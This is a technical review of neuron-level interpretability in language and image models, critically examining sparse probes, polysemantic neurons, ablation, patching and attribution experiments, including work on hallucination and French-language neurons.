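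A neuron that correlates with a selected neuron isn't necessarily a substitute for it. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and 0.7 with a partner neuron, the partner's correlation with the label could be anything from −0.47 to 0.89. The range becomes informative only when the two neurons are much more closely correlated. At 0.97, it runs from 0.06 to 0.52. The highest partner correlations for the 22 neurons ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so some have near-copies and others may not.

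The overlap between resamples is more direct evidence of instability. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that two selections share about 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Both are far above chance, since two random sets of ten from the whole network would almost never share a neuron. They are also above the 0.33 expected if the penalty picked one neuron at random from each pair of interchangeable neurons. The penalty evidently selects some of these neurons more consistently than others, but a new sample of questions would replace between a fifth and two-fifths of the list.

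At most 25% of the selected neurons reappeared near the top under an L2 penalty. Cavus and colleagues treat anything below 50% as a warning sign. An L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons, so a low figure is expected if the selected neurons belong to correlated groups. But in much smaller models, and for ordinary grammatical categories, Fan and colleagues found that rankings by L2 weights shared at most 29% of their top neurons with any other method. A 50% threshold would therefore flag nearly every selection, so this check adds little to the other two.

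### Different neurons with the same signal

The sets selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Cavus and colleagues report a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ that four neurons would coincide by chance. That figure assumes neurons are drawn at random from the entire network, which makes even a small overlap look unlikely. The single shared neuron has a reported probability of 1 in 10,000. Neurons could also recur because a few high-variance ones tend to be selected whatever the labels are. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how often that happens.

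The probes nonetheless worked to some extent on each other's questions. The NQ-Open probe had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two selections shared no neurons. This is probably the clearest evidence that the selected neurons are not unique, because two separate sets both carry information about which biomedical questions the model gets wrong. Transfer from BioASQ to NQ-Open was weaker, with an AUC of 0.646.

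These transfers are less useful in practice than you would expect from their AUCs. The NQ-Open probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, because the threshold it had learned didn't suit the new questions. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy was 50% on both other datasets, no better than guessing.

Unit 4146 in layer 16 may be more stable than the other selected neurons. It was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma 3 4B, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma. The two models share their origins, so the MedGemma result isn't independent confirmation, and Cavus and colleagues present the neuron only as a target for further tests.

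They conclude that detection and localisation are separate claims. That seems right, and it also applies to choosing between neurons and a reduced layer. If several sets of neurons give nearly the same prediction, a list of ten neurons describes one convenient way to read the signal, much as one set of weights on principal components does.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A perfectly stable selection could still contain neurons that respond to more than the property. The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" are an example, since each also responds to unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Invented activations show how adding up three such neurons can still identify the phrase:

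| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| First unrelated phrase | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second unrelated phrase | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Third unrelated phrase | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the three neurons responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", but a threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations detects "social security" perfectly. The phrase corresponds to the combination of neurons, which is an example of superposition, and none of the three is a "social security neuron" in any useful sense.

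The network's weights offer some indirect support. In a simple model of superposition, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases so that they stay off unless several inputs occur together. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found that the early layers stood out as this model predicts. They infer that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Other causes could produce such weights, so the activations are stronger evidence.

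A more recent model shows the same pattern in a later layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt that required translating the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found three polysemantic neurons that were active together, but no neuron dedicated to red. Some transcoder units combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

### The French neuron

The neurons most likely to have a single meaning are those that respond to the language or type of a text. Gurnee and colleagues recorded their French neuron token by token and found it active on French tokens of many kinds, not just nouns, and mostly inactive elsewhere. Fixing it at zero harmed the model's predictions mainly on French text.

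The neuron is also active on French names in English text and on other words strongly associated with France, so it still isn't exactly a detector of French. Similarly, many neurons for programming languages are inactive on code comments. One can count these cases as exceptions or conclude that each neuron represents something slightly different from the experimenter's label.

Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is very difficult. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, for a neuron that seems to respond to French, one would first have to define French precisely, then check the neuron against that definition over billions of tokens. Even then, the neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in that text. They therefore claim only that such neurons are apparently monosemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to one thing.

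### Superposition and composition

Either superposition or composition could explain why several neurons predict a property much better than one does. In composition, the label is a union of things that have their own neurons, like "athlete", or an intersection of them, like "living female footballer".

| | Superposition | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "social security" | athlete | living female footballer |
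| Accuracy with one neuron | low | low | low |
| Accuracy with several neurons | high | high | high |
| Active on one positive example | several neurons | one neuron | all the neurons |
| Each neuron on other text | unrelated things | one sport | one property |

Accuracy is the same in all three columns, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The number of active neurons identifies a union, but distinguishing superposition from an intersection requires the last row, which can only be filled in by looking at text beyond the probe's dataset.

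Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that looked like detectors for athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most responded to anything about the sport, including the names of its athletes. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A neuron for Canada could predict hockey quite well on a dataset of athletes' names, so its accuracy on that dataset can't be used to tell whether it responds to hockey or to Canada.

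Features can also combine across layers. A probe on one layer would miss this, and Gurnee and colleagues leave it aside.

### Precision and recall as clues

Precision and recall help narrow down the explanation. Suppose 30% of the athletes in a dataset are footballers, and a probe uses only a football neuron. Nearly everyone it labels an athlete is one, so its precision is close to 1, but its recall is only 0.3, as expected of a neuron that responds to a narrower category than the label.

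High recall with low precision is more ambiguous, since the neuron may either represent a broader category than the label or be polysemantic. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases all had higher recall than precision and were polysemantic. The neuron for passive verbs also had higher recall than precision, but its false positives were grammatically related to the label, so it seems to represent a somewhat broader category.

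Examining the false alarms is therefore more informative than counting them. If they are all related to the label, the label is probably too narrow, but if they have nothing in common, the neuron is probably polysemantic.

### Rare negatives

Precision depends on which negative examples the dataset contains. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were random tokens from elsewhere. But titles accounted for less than half of all the neuron's activations. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of tokens to affect the score much.

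Suppose a neuron is active on every title token and on one in 1,000 other tokens. In a dataset with 1,000 title tokens and 9,000 others, it would raise about nine false alarms, so its precision would be 99%. If title tokens make up one in 2,000 tokens of ordinary text, a million tokens would contain 500 of them and about 1,000 false alarms, so the same neuron's precision would fall to 33%.

If the negatives that trigger false alarms are very rare, a test sample may contain none of them. Something that occurs once in a million tokens has a 99% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 tokens, though it occurs about 1,000 times in a billion. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in text where the property shouldn't occur, such as English documents for the French neuron.

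### Strongest examples

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. This can reveal meanings that the probe's dataset left out, but it covers only a small part of what the neuron does.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They treated each channel, a set of units that apply the same filter across the image, as one neuron. They set the neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

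The 0.26% figure understates the importance of strong activations. Fifteen images are only 0.03% of the dataset, so each had almost nine times the average effect. The total also adds up the absolute size of every change, so slight changes on tens of thousands of images could make up much of it. Still, the top 15 images show very little of the neuron's behaviour, and weaker activations can have a different meaning. One neuron in the last block of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals.

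Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as snow and dogs, with the weights fitted to the neuron's activations on all images. One can test the description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new images.

Language models show a similar contrast between strong and weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model did about as well on neurons from Gemma 3 4B as on transcoder units. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse on the neurons. Neurons can look as clear as learned features when only their strongest examples are read, but a linear probe also uses their weaker activations.

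### The two-word phrase test

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared probe accuracy with the text that most activates a unit, using 1,500 two-word phrases whose words occur together much more often than chance would predict. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 negatives, half of the negatives with only the first word and half with only the second. They fitted probes on MLP hidden units or transcoder units from the first six layers. They then took the best single unit across those layers and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase.

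The AUC columns below give the lowest and highest layer averages. The routed neurons belong to Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that splits each MLP layer into many small networks and uses only a few for each token.

| Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
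| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

The paper reports a headline AUC of 0.988 for neurons without giving the number of neurons or the layer. This value falls within the range for eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and one neuron doesn't come close to it in any layer. The 0.0% and 75.6% figures are for one unit, chosen from the best layer for each phrase. The contrast between 0.988 and 0.0% may therefore compare a probe on eight neurons with the strongest example of one neuron. The gap is still striking with the one-neuron AUCs, but those were not nearly perfect.

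A neuron can have a perfect AUC and still respond more strongly to unrelated text, because the negatives are so limited. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 on "social security", 0.5 on text with only one of the words, and 9 on something unrelated, its AUC is perfect because the unrelated text isn't in the dataset.

A polysemantic neuron would often fail this test even if it responded to the target phrase as strongly as to anything else. If each neuron responded equally to 50 phrases, its strongest example would contain the target phrase about 2% of the time, or for 30 of the 1,500 phrases. In Gemma 3 4B, this happened for none of them, which suggests that the target phrase usually activated the neuron well below its maximum.

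The other rows suggest that AUC is a poor guide to what a unit responds to most. Single routed neurons in Gemma 4 had AUCs similar to or lower than those of Qwen's neurons, but their strongest examples contained the phrase over 30 times as often. One reason may be that Gemma 4 has about 90,000 routed neurons in each layer, compared with roughly 10,000 in the other two models, so more of them can specialise. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B also had similar AUCs, but the one in the table, which was trained to work at several sizes at once, matched 21.7% of phrases, while an ordinary one matched 2.6%.

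### What a neuron's name claims

Calling a neuron a "French neuron" or a "hallucination neuron" makes a claim about all the text the network might process and all its other neurons. A probe's test score is evidence only that the selected neurons predict the label on examples like those in the test set.

The name "French neuron" is reasonable because recordings on individual tokens support it, with known exceptions. The evidence supports using a few of the hallucination neurons as a rough detector on similar questions. It doesn't yet show that these neurons respond to falsehood rather than difficulty, and it suggests that other neurons would also work.

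## Whether the network uses the selected neurons

A probe can succeed on a neuron that has no effect on the network's output. An MLP neuron affects later layers only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, which is its activation aⱼ multiplied by a fixed direction dⱼ. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, but every entry of dⱼ is zero. A probe on this neuron alone would detect French with 100% accuracy, yet deleting the neuron would not change the network's output.

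In less extreme cases, the direction dⱼ might have almost no effect on what later layers compute, or another unit might add the opposite vector whenever this one is active. Conversely, LLaMA2-13B depends on its massive activations, but a probe could learn almost nothing from them because they hardly vary between texts.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a sparse probe's low capacity makes its success a more reliable sign that the network uses a property downstream, but they also list "limited insight into causation" among the method's weaknesses. Low capacity doesn't help establish causation, because even a probe with a single weight would succeed on the useless unit above.

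### Ways to change an activation

Interventions on a neuron differ in the value that replaces its activation. The neuron in the earlier example averages 2.1 on French sentences and 0.3 on others, and its activation on a particular French token might be 2.5.

| Intervention | New activation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the neuron's average over a dataset | 1.2, if half the data is French |
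| Scaling | α × the old activation | 5.0 for α = 2 |
| Shifting | old activation + α × (other class's average − own class's average) | 0.7 for α = 1 |
| Patching | the neuron's activation on another input | 0.4, for some English token |

Ablation is the oldest of these methods in work on individual neurons. Antverg and Belinkov cite *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), as one of the earlier papers that used it.

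Setting a hidden unit to zero is a sensible way to turn it off if it is normally inactive. It makes less sense for a hidden-state coordinate that averages 5 on masculine nouns and 6 on feminine ones, because zero is far from both averages. Mean ablation avoids extreme values, but it can still produce a combination of activations that no text would produce. Patching several neurons at once uses values that occurred together on another input, but never alongside the rest of the target's activations.

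If ablating a neuron has no effect, the network may not use it, or other neurons may make up for its absence. A positive result needs a control, because a large enough change to any group of neurons will damage the output.

### Gender and tense in M-BERT

Working in English, Spanish and French, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons (hidden-state coordinates) in one layer of M-BERT for every word that had the attribute being studied. They then let the remaining layers predict each word. They did not mask any words, so the unchanged representation already contained information about the word to be predicted.

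They counted the errors and checked how many had the right lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the attribute. An intervention on tense that turns "makes" into "made" changes only the tense, while one that turns it into "prepared" also changes the meaning.

Ablation was almost useless for this purpose. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and with 600 to 700 neurons ablated it mostly predicted punctuation. Reversing the ranking sometimes gave better results than the original.

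Shifting the neurons towards the other class worked much better than setting them to zero. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences (the Probeless ranking) made the model get 49% of words wrong, and 37% of all its predictions had the right lemma but the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made it get only 1% wrong, and none of those errors had the right lemma with the wrong gender.

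About three-quarters of the errors from shifting were therefore changes of gender alone. General damage to the representation would have caused much more varied errors, so this is good evidence that later layers respond to gender information in those neurons.

Shifting the neurons gives weaker evidence about how much the network normally depends on them, because the shifts were very large. The highest-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between its class averages, and lower-ranked neurons moved by smaller multiples. If the highest-ranked neuron's averages differed by 1.8, it would move by 14.4, probably far outside its usual range. Antverg and Belinkov chose this setting because smaller shifts changed the attribute less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors.

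The table compares three rankings of neurons. For each ranking, it gives the share of predictions with the right lemma but the wrong attribute, measured at the point where shifting more neurons barely raised that share, and the number of neurons shifted by then.

| Attribute and layer | Probe weights | Gaussian search | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% with 60 | 26% with 150 | 38% with 30 |
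| English tense, 7 | 37% with 50 | 34% with 70 | 34% with 30 |
| English tense, 12 | 51% with 60 | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% with 50 | 25% with 80 | 37% with 50 |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% with 50 | 31% with 50 | 33% with 30 |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

The Gaussian search had ranked neurons best for predicting attributes from small sets, but it was usually the worst method here. Mean difference, which had usually predicted attributes less well than the other two methods, needed the fewest neurons and often changed the attribute most. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, mean difference and probe weights did about equally well, and the Gaussian search again did worse.

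Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends to select neurons that the model uses. However, their test favours that ranking, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference. The top 50 neurons by mean difference therefore move further in total than 50 chosen by another ranking. A fairer comparison would move each ranking's neurons the same total distance. The gap between the Gaussian search and probe weights is harder to explain by this bias, since neither ranks by mean difference. The best neurons for prediction and for intervention therefore do seem to differ.

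### One French neuron in a small and a large model

Setting Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron to zero worsens predictions mainly on French text, but how much depends greatly on the model. Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect by the language model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Setting one neuron to zero raised the average loss on French sequences by 8% in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

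Zero ablation is a fair test here because the neuron, an MLP hidden unit, is mostly inactive outside French. Setting it to zero on French text gives it about the value it usually has on other text. The effect is also specific to French, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. At least in the small model, the neuron predicts French and the network uses it to process French.

Redundancy could explain the much smaller effect in the large model. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the next word being French, where s is the sum of the contributions from its French neurons. If one neuron contributes 6, the probability is 99.75%, and ablating that neuron reduces it to 50%. If ten neurons contribute 0.6 each, ablating one reduces the probability only to 99.55%.

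When the next word is French, the loss is −ln p, so ablating one of the ten neurons raises it by 0.002, while ablating all ten together raises it by 0.69. The increases from ablating each neuron separately add up to only 0.02. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore miss that they matter as a group.

The larger model has about 43 times as many MLP hidden units as the smaller one, and ablating one neuron had an effect 40 times smaller. The match may be a coincidence, but it is roughly what one would expect if the number of French neurons grew in proportion to the total and each contributed equally. Other explanations are possible, such as the larger model being better at using attention to pick up the language from earlier words. Ablating the neuron together with others that respond to French would help decide between these explanations, because if the neurons are redundant, the joint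 effect should be much larger than the sum of the separate ones.

### Scaling hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues took the neurons that predict false answers and multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model generated its answers. They scaled only neurons with positive weights in the probe, so a larger contribution from any of them made the probe more likely to predict a hallucination.

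They hypothesized that these neurons make a model too compliant, so it invents an answer instead of declining to give one. They therefore measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise in a question, following misleading information in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and obeying harmful instructions. Across six models, compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. It rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

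This is some evidence that the neurons affect behaviour beyond factual questions, but compliance sometimes fell at intermediate scaling factors. Gao and colleagues attribute this to activations outside the model's normal range. Such activations also make the rest of the curve harder to interpret, because they might make the model worse at detecting a false premise. Scaling random neurons that contribute as much to the MLP's output as the selected neurons would show how much of the rise in compliance this effect could cause.

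Cavus and colleagues did include random neurons from the same layers when they repeated the intervention. They measured the share of correct answers on 500 held-out questions, averaged over five runs.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random-neuron baseline | 48.2% | 50.4% |

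In Gemma, suppressing the nine selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but the random baseline was also 1.4 points below the unchanged model. Only the remaining 1.0 point, about two-fifths of the effect, is specific to the selected set. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the random baseline was 1.8 points above the unchanged model, twice as large a change. If suppressing random neurons can change accuracy by that much in either direction, the 1.0-point difference in Gemma is hard to distinguish from chance.

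Cavus and colleagues call the effects statistically significant and beyond the random baseline. Their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, so it supports the claim of significance but not the claim that the effects exceed the random baseline. The p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, may also be too small. A fall of 0.9 points is only four or five questions out of 500, so the test presumably pooled the five runs, and repeated answers to the same questions are not independent.

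The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because accuracy should have risen if the suppressed neurons caused false answers, but it fell. This may be because Cavus and colleagues changed every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that predict correct answers. It may also be because they counted refusals as incorrect. If suppression makes a model less compliant, as Gao and colleagues argue, the model may refuse more often and score worse without making up more facts. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether suppression harms the model's general abilities, which they call the most important remaining test.

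### Patching the input to a probe

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* uses patching to argue that its selected neurons have a causal role in detecting machine-written text. For each human-written text, the experiment replaced the selected hidden-state coordinates with their values from a machine-written text of the same type, such as news. It then tested whether a probe on all 9,216 coordinates changed its prediction from "human" to "machine".

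Patching the selected neurons changed 1.1% to 8.2% of predictions, depending on the text generator, or 10 to 16 times as many as patching random sets of the same size. Patching in the opposite direction changed 0.7% to 5.7%, or 7 to 12 times as many as random sets. Mean ablation lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

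But these interventions change only the activations that the probe receives, after BERT has finished running. Changing a coordinate of layer 3 inside BERT would also alter layers 4 to 12, which stay the same here. The results therefore show which coordinates affect the probe, not which ones BERT uses. Testing BERT itself would require rerunning the later layers and measuring something BERT does, such as predicting missing words.

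For a linear probe, no experiment is needed to find the effect of patching. The change in the probe's score before it becomes a probability is

Δscore = Σ over selected j of wⱼ(donor's aⱼ − target's aⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight on coordinate j, and the prediction changes if this sum is large enough to cross the threshold. An L1-penalised probe had selected these coordinates because they separate the two classes, so a second probe trained on the same data will tend to give them useful weights too. They should beat random coordinates by a wide margin even if BERT makes no use of them.

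The formula also helps explain why patching had a larger effect than mean ablation. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a neuron's overall average lies halfway between its two class averages. Mean ablation therefore moves the score, on average, half as far as patching does.

The study concludes that the selected neurons are sufficient to produce "machine" predictions. That claim is too strong, because patching left at least nine out of ten predictions the same. Its other conclusion, that the information is redundant, fits the results better, because the probe can still use thousands of other coordinates.

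### A much larger effect from zeroing

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that setting a few probe-selected neurons to zero had a far larger effect. They trained a small neural network, the probe, on one layer's hidden state to predict whether a language model would solve a problem correctly. They then ranked the hidden-state coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them, and set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained for reasoning. Without any intervention, the model solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH500.

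| Layer | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The network clearly depends on something in these coordinates, but it may not be the information that the probe found. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. If the model needs those coordinates only as constants, as LLaMA2-13B needs its massive activations, replacing them with their averages would do no harm. This would be simple to test. Random neurons are a poor control for this possibility because, if a layer has two such coordinates, a random 1% of its neurons would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

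In another, more useful control, they trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token instead of the model's success. Zeroing its top 1% of neurons left accuracy between 75.2% and 77.4%, so the procedure doesn't automatically select neurons the model needs.

They also argue that the neurons are specific to reasoning. Zeroing the selected neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than 4 points. This is suggestive, but a damaged model also has more chances to go wrong in a long derivation than in a short factual answer.

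### Selecting neurons by their effect

One can also select neurons by their effects from the start, rather than selecting them by how well they predict a label and testing their effects afterwards. Part of an MLP hidden unit's effect can be computed from the weights. Multiplying dⱼ by the matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score (logit) for each possible next token gives the unit's direct effect on every token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are active on sentence-ending punctuation. These neurons made most capitalised tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely. The lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the network produce web addresses.

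This calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. Attribution includes those effects. In the experiment on singular and plural verbs mentioned earlier, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and scored each unit by

attribution = average of Δaⱼ × ∂m/∂aⱼ

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one ("are" and "is" for "The parents"), Δaⱼ is the difference in the unit's activation between the two openings, and ∂m/∂aⱼ is the gradient, or how much m changes per unit of activation. The first factor is close to what a mean-difference ranking measures. The second measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron, which no probe score takes into account. In an invented example, the two rankings are exact opposites:

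| Neuron | Difference in activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on later layers | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak effect | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Strong effect | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so Arora and colleagues tried two ways of improving the estimate. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at ten points between the activations for the two openings. RelP computes a single gradient while treating some parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants. Both methods are approximations, but in the final test they intervened directly on the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. They selected units using 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 other pairs.

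The test has two parts. For faithfulness, they set every unit outside the selected set, or circuit, to its average and measured how much of m survived:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the other units left unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness helps detect the redundancy problem, because m would stay high after the selected neurons were ablated if other neurons could compensate for them.

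With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP hidden units scored close to perfect on both measures, and circuits of sparse autoencoder units had to be about the same size. With integrated gradients, the MLP circuits had to be somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, so part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from the attribution method. Arora and colleagues also report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models.

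These circuits are small for a whole network, but 200 neurons is far more than the handful in a typical sparse probe. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. The sentences also follow fixed patterns.

Attribution requires a specific output to explain, such as the choice between "is" and "are", but many labels that people probe for do not correspond to one. For example, knowing that a text is French changes the probability of almost every next word. The experimenter would have to choose a measure such as the total loss, and the selected neurons would depend on that choice.

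In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons for that question. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting a capital's name. Scaling a single group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capitals of other states.

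They then scaled just one neuron from the group for naming capitals, by factors from 0 to 2, across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore have a large effect even in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is larger than the Pythia model in which ablating a French neuron had little effect. However, Gurnee and colleagues found their neuron with a probe, while Arora and colleagues chose the neuron with the highest attribution in its group, on questions that all depend on the same final step.
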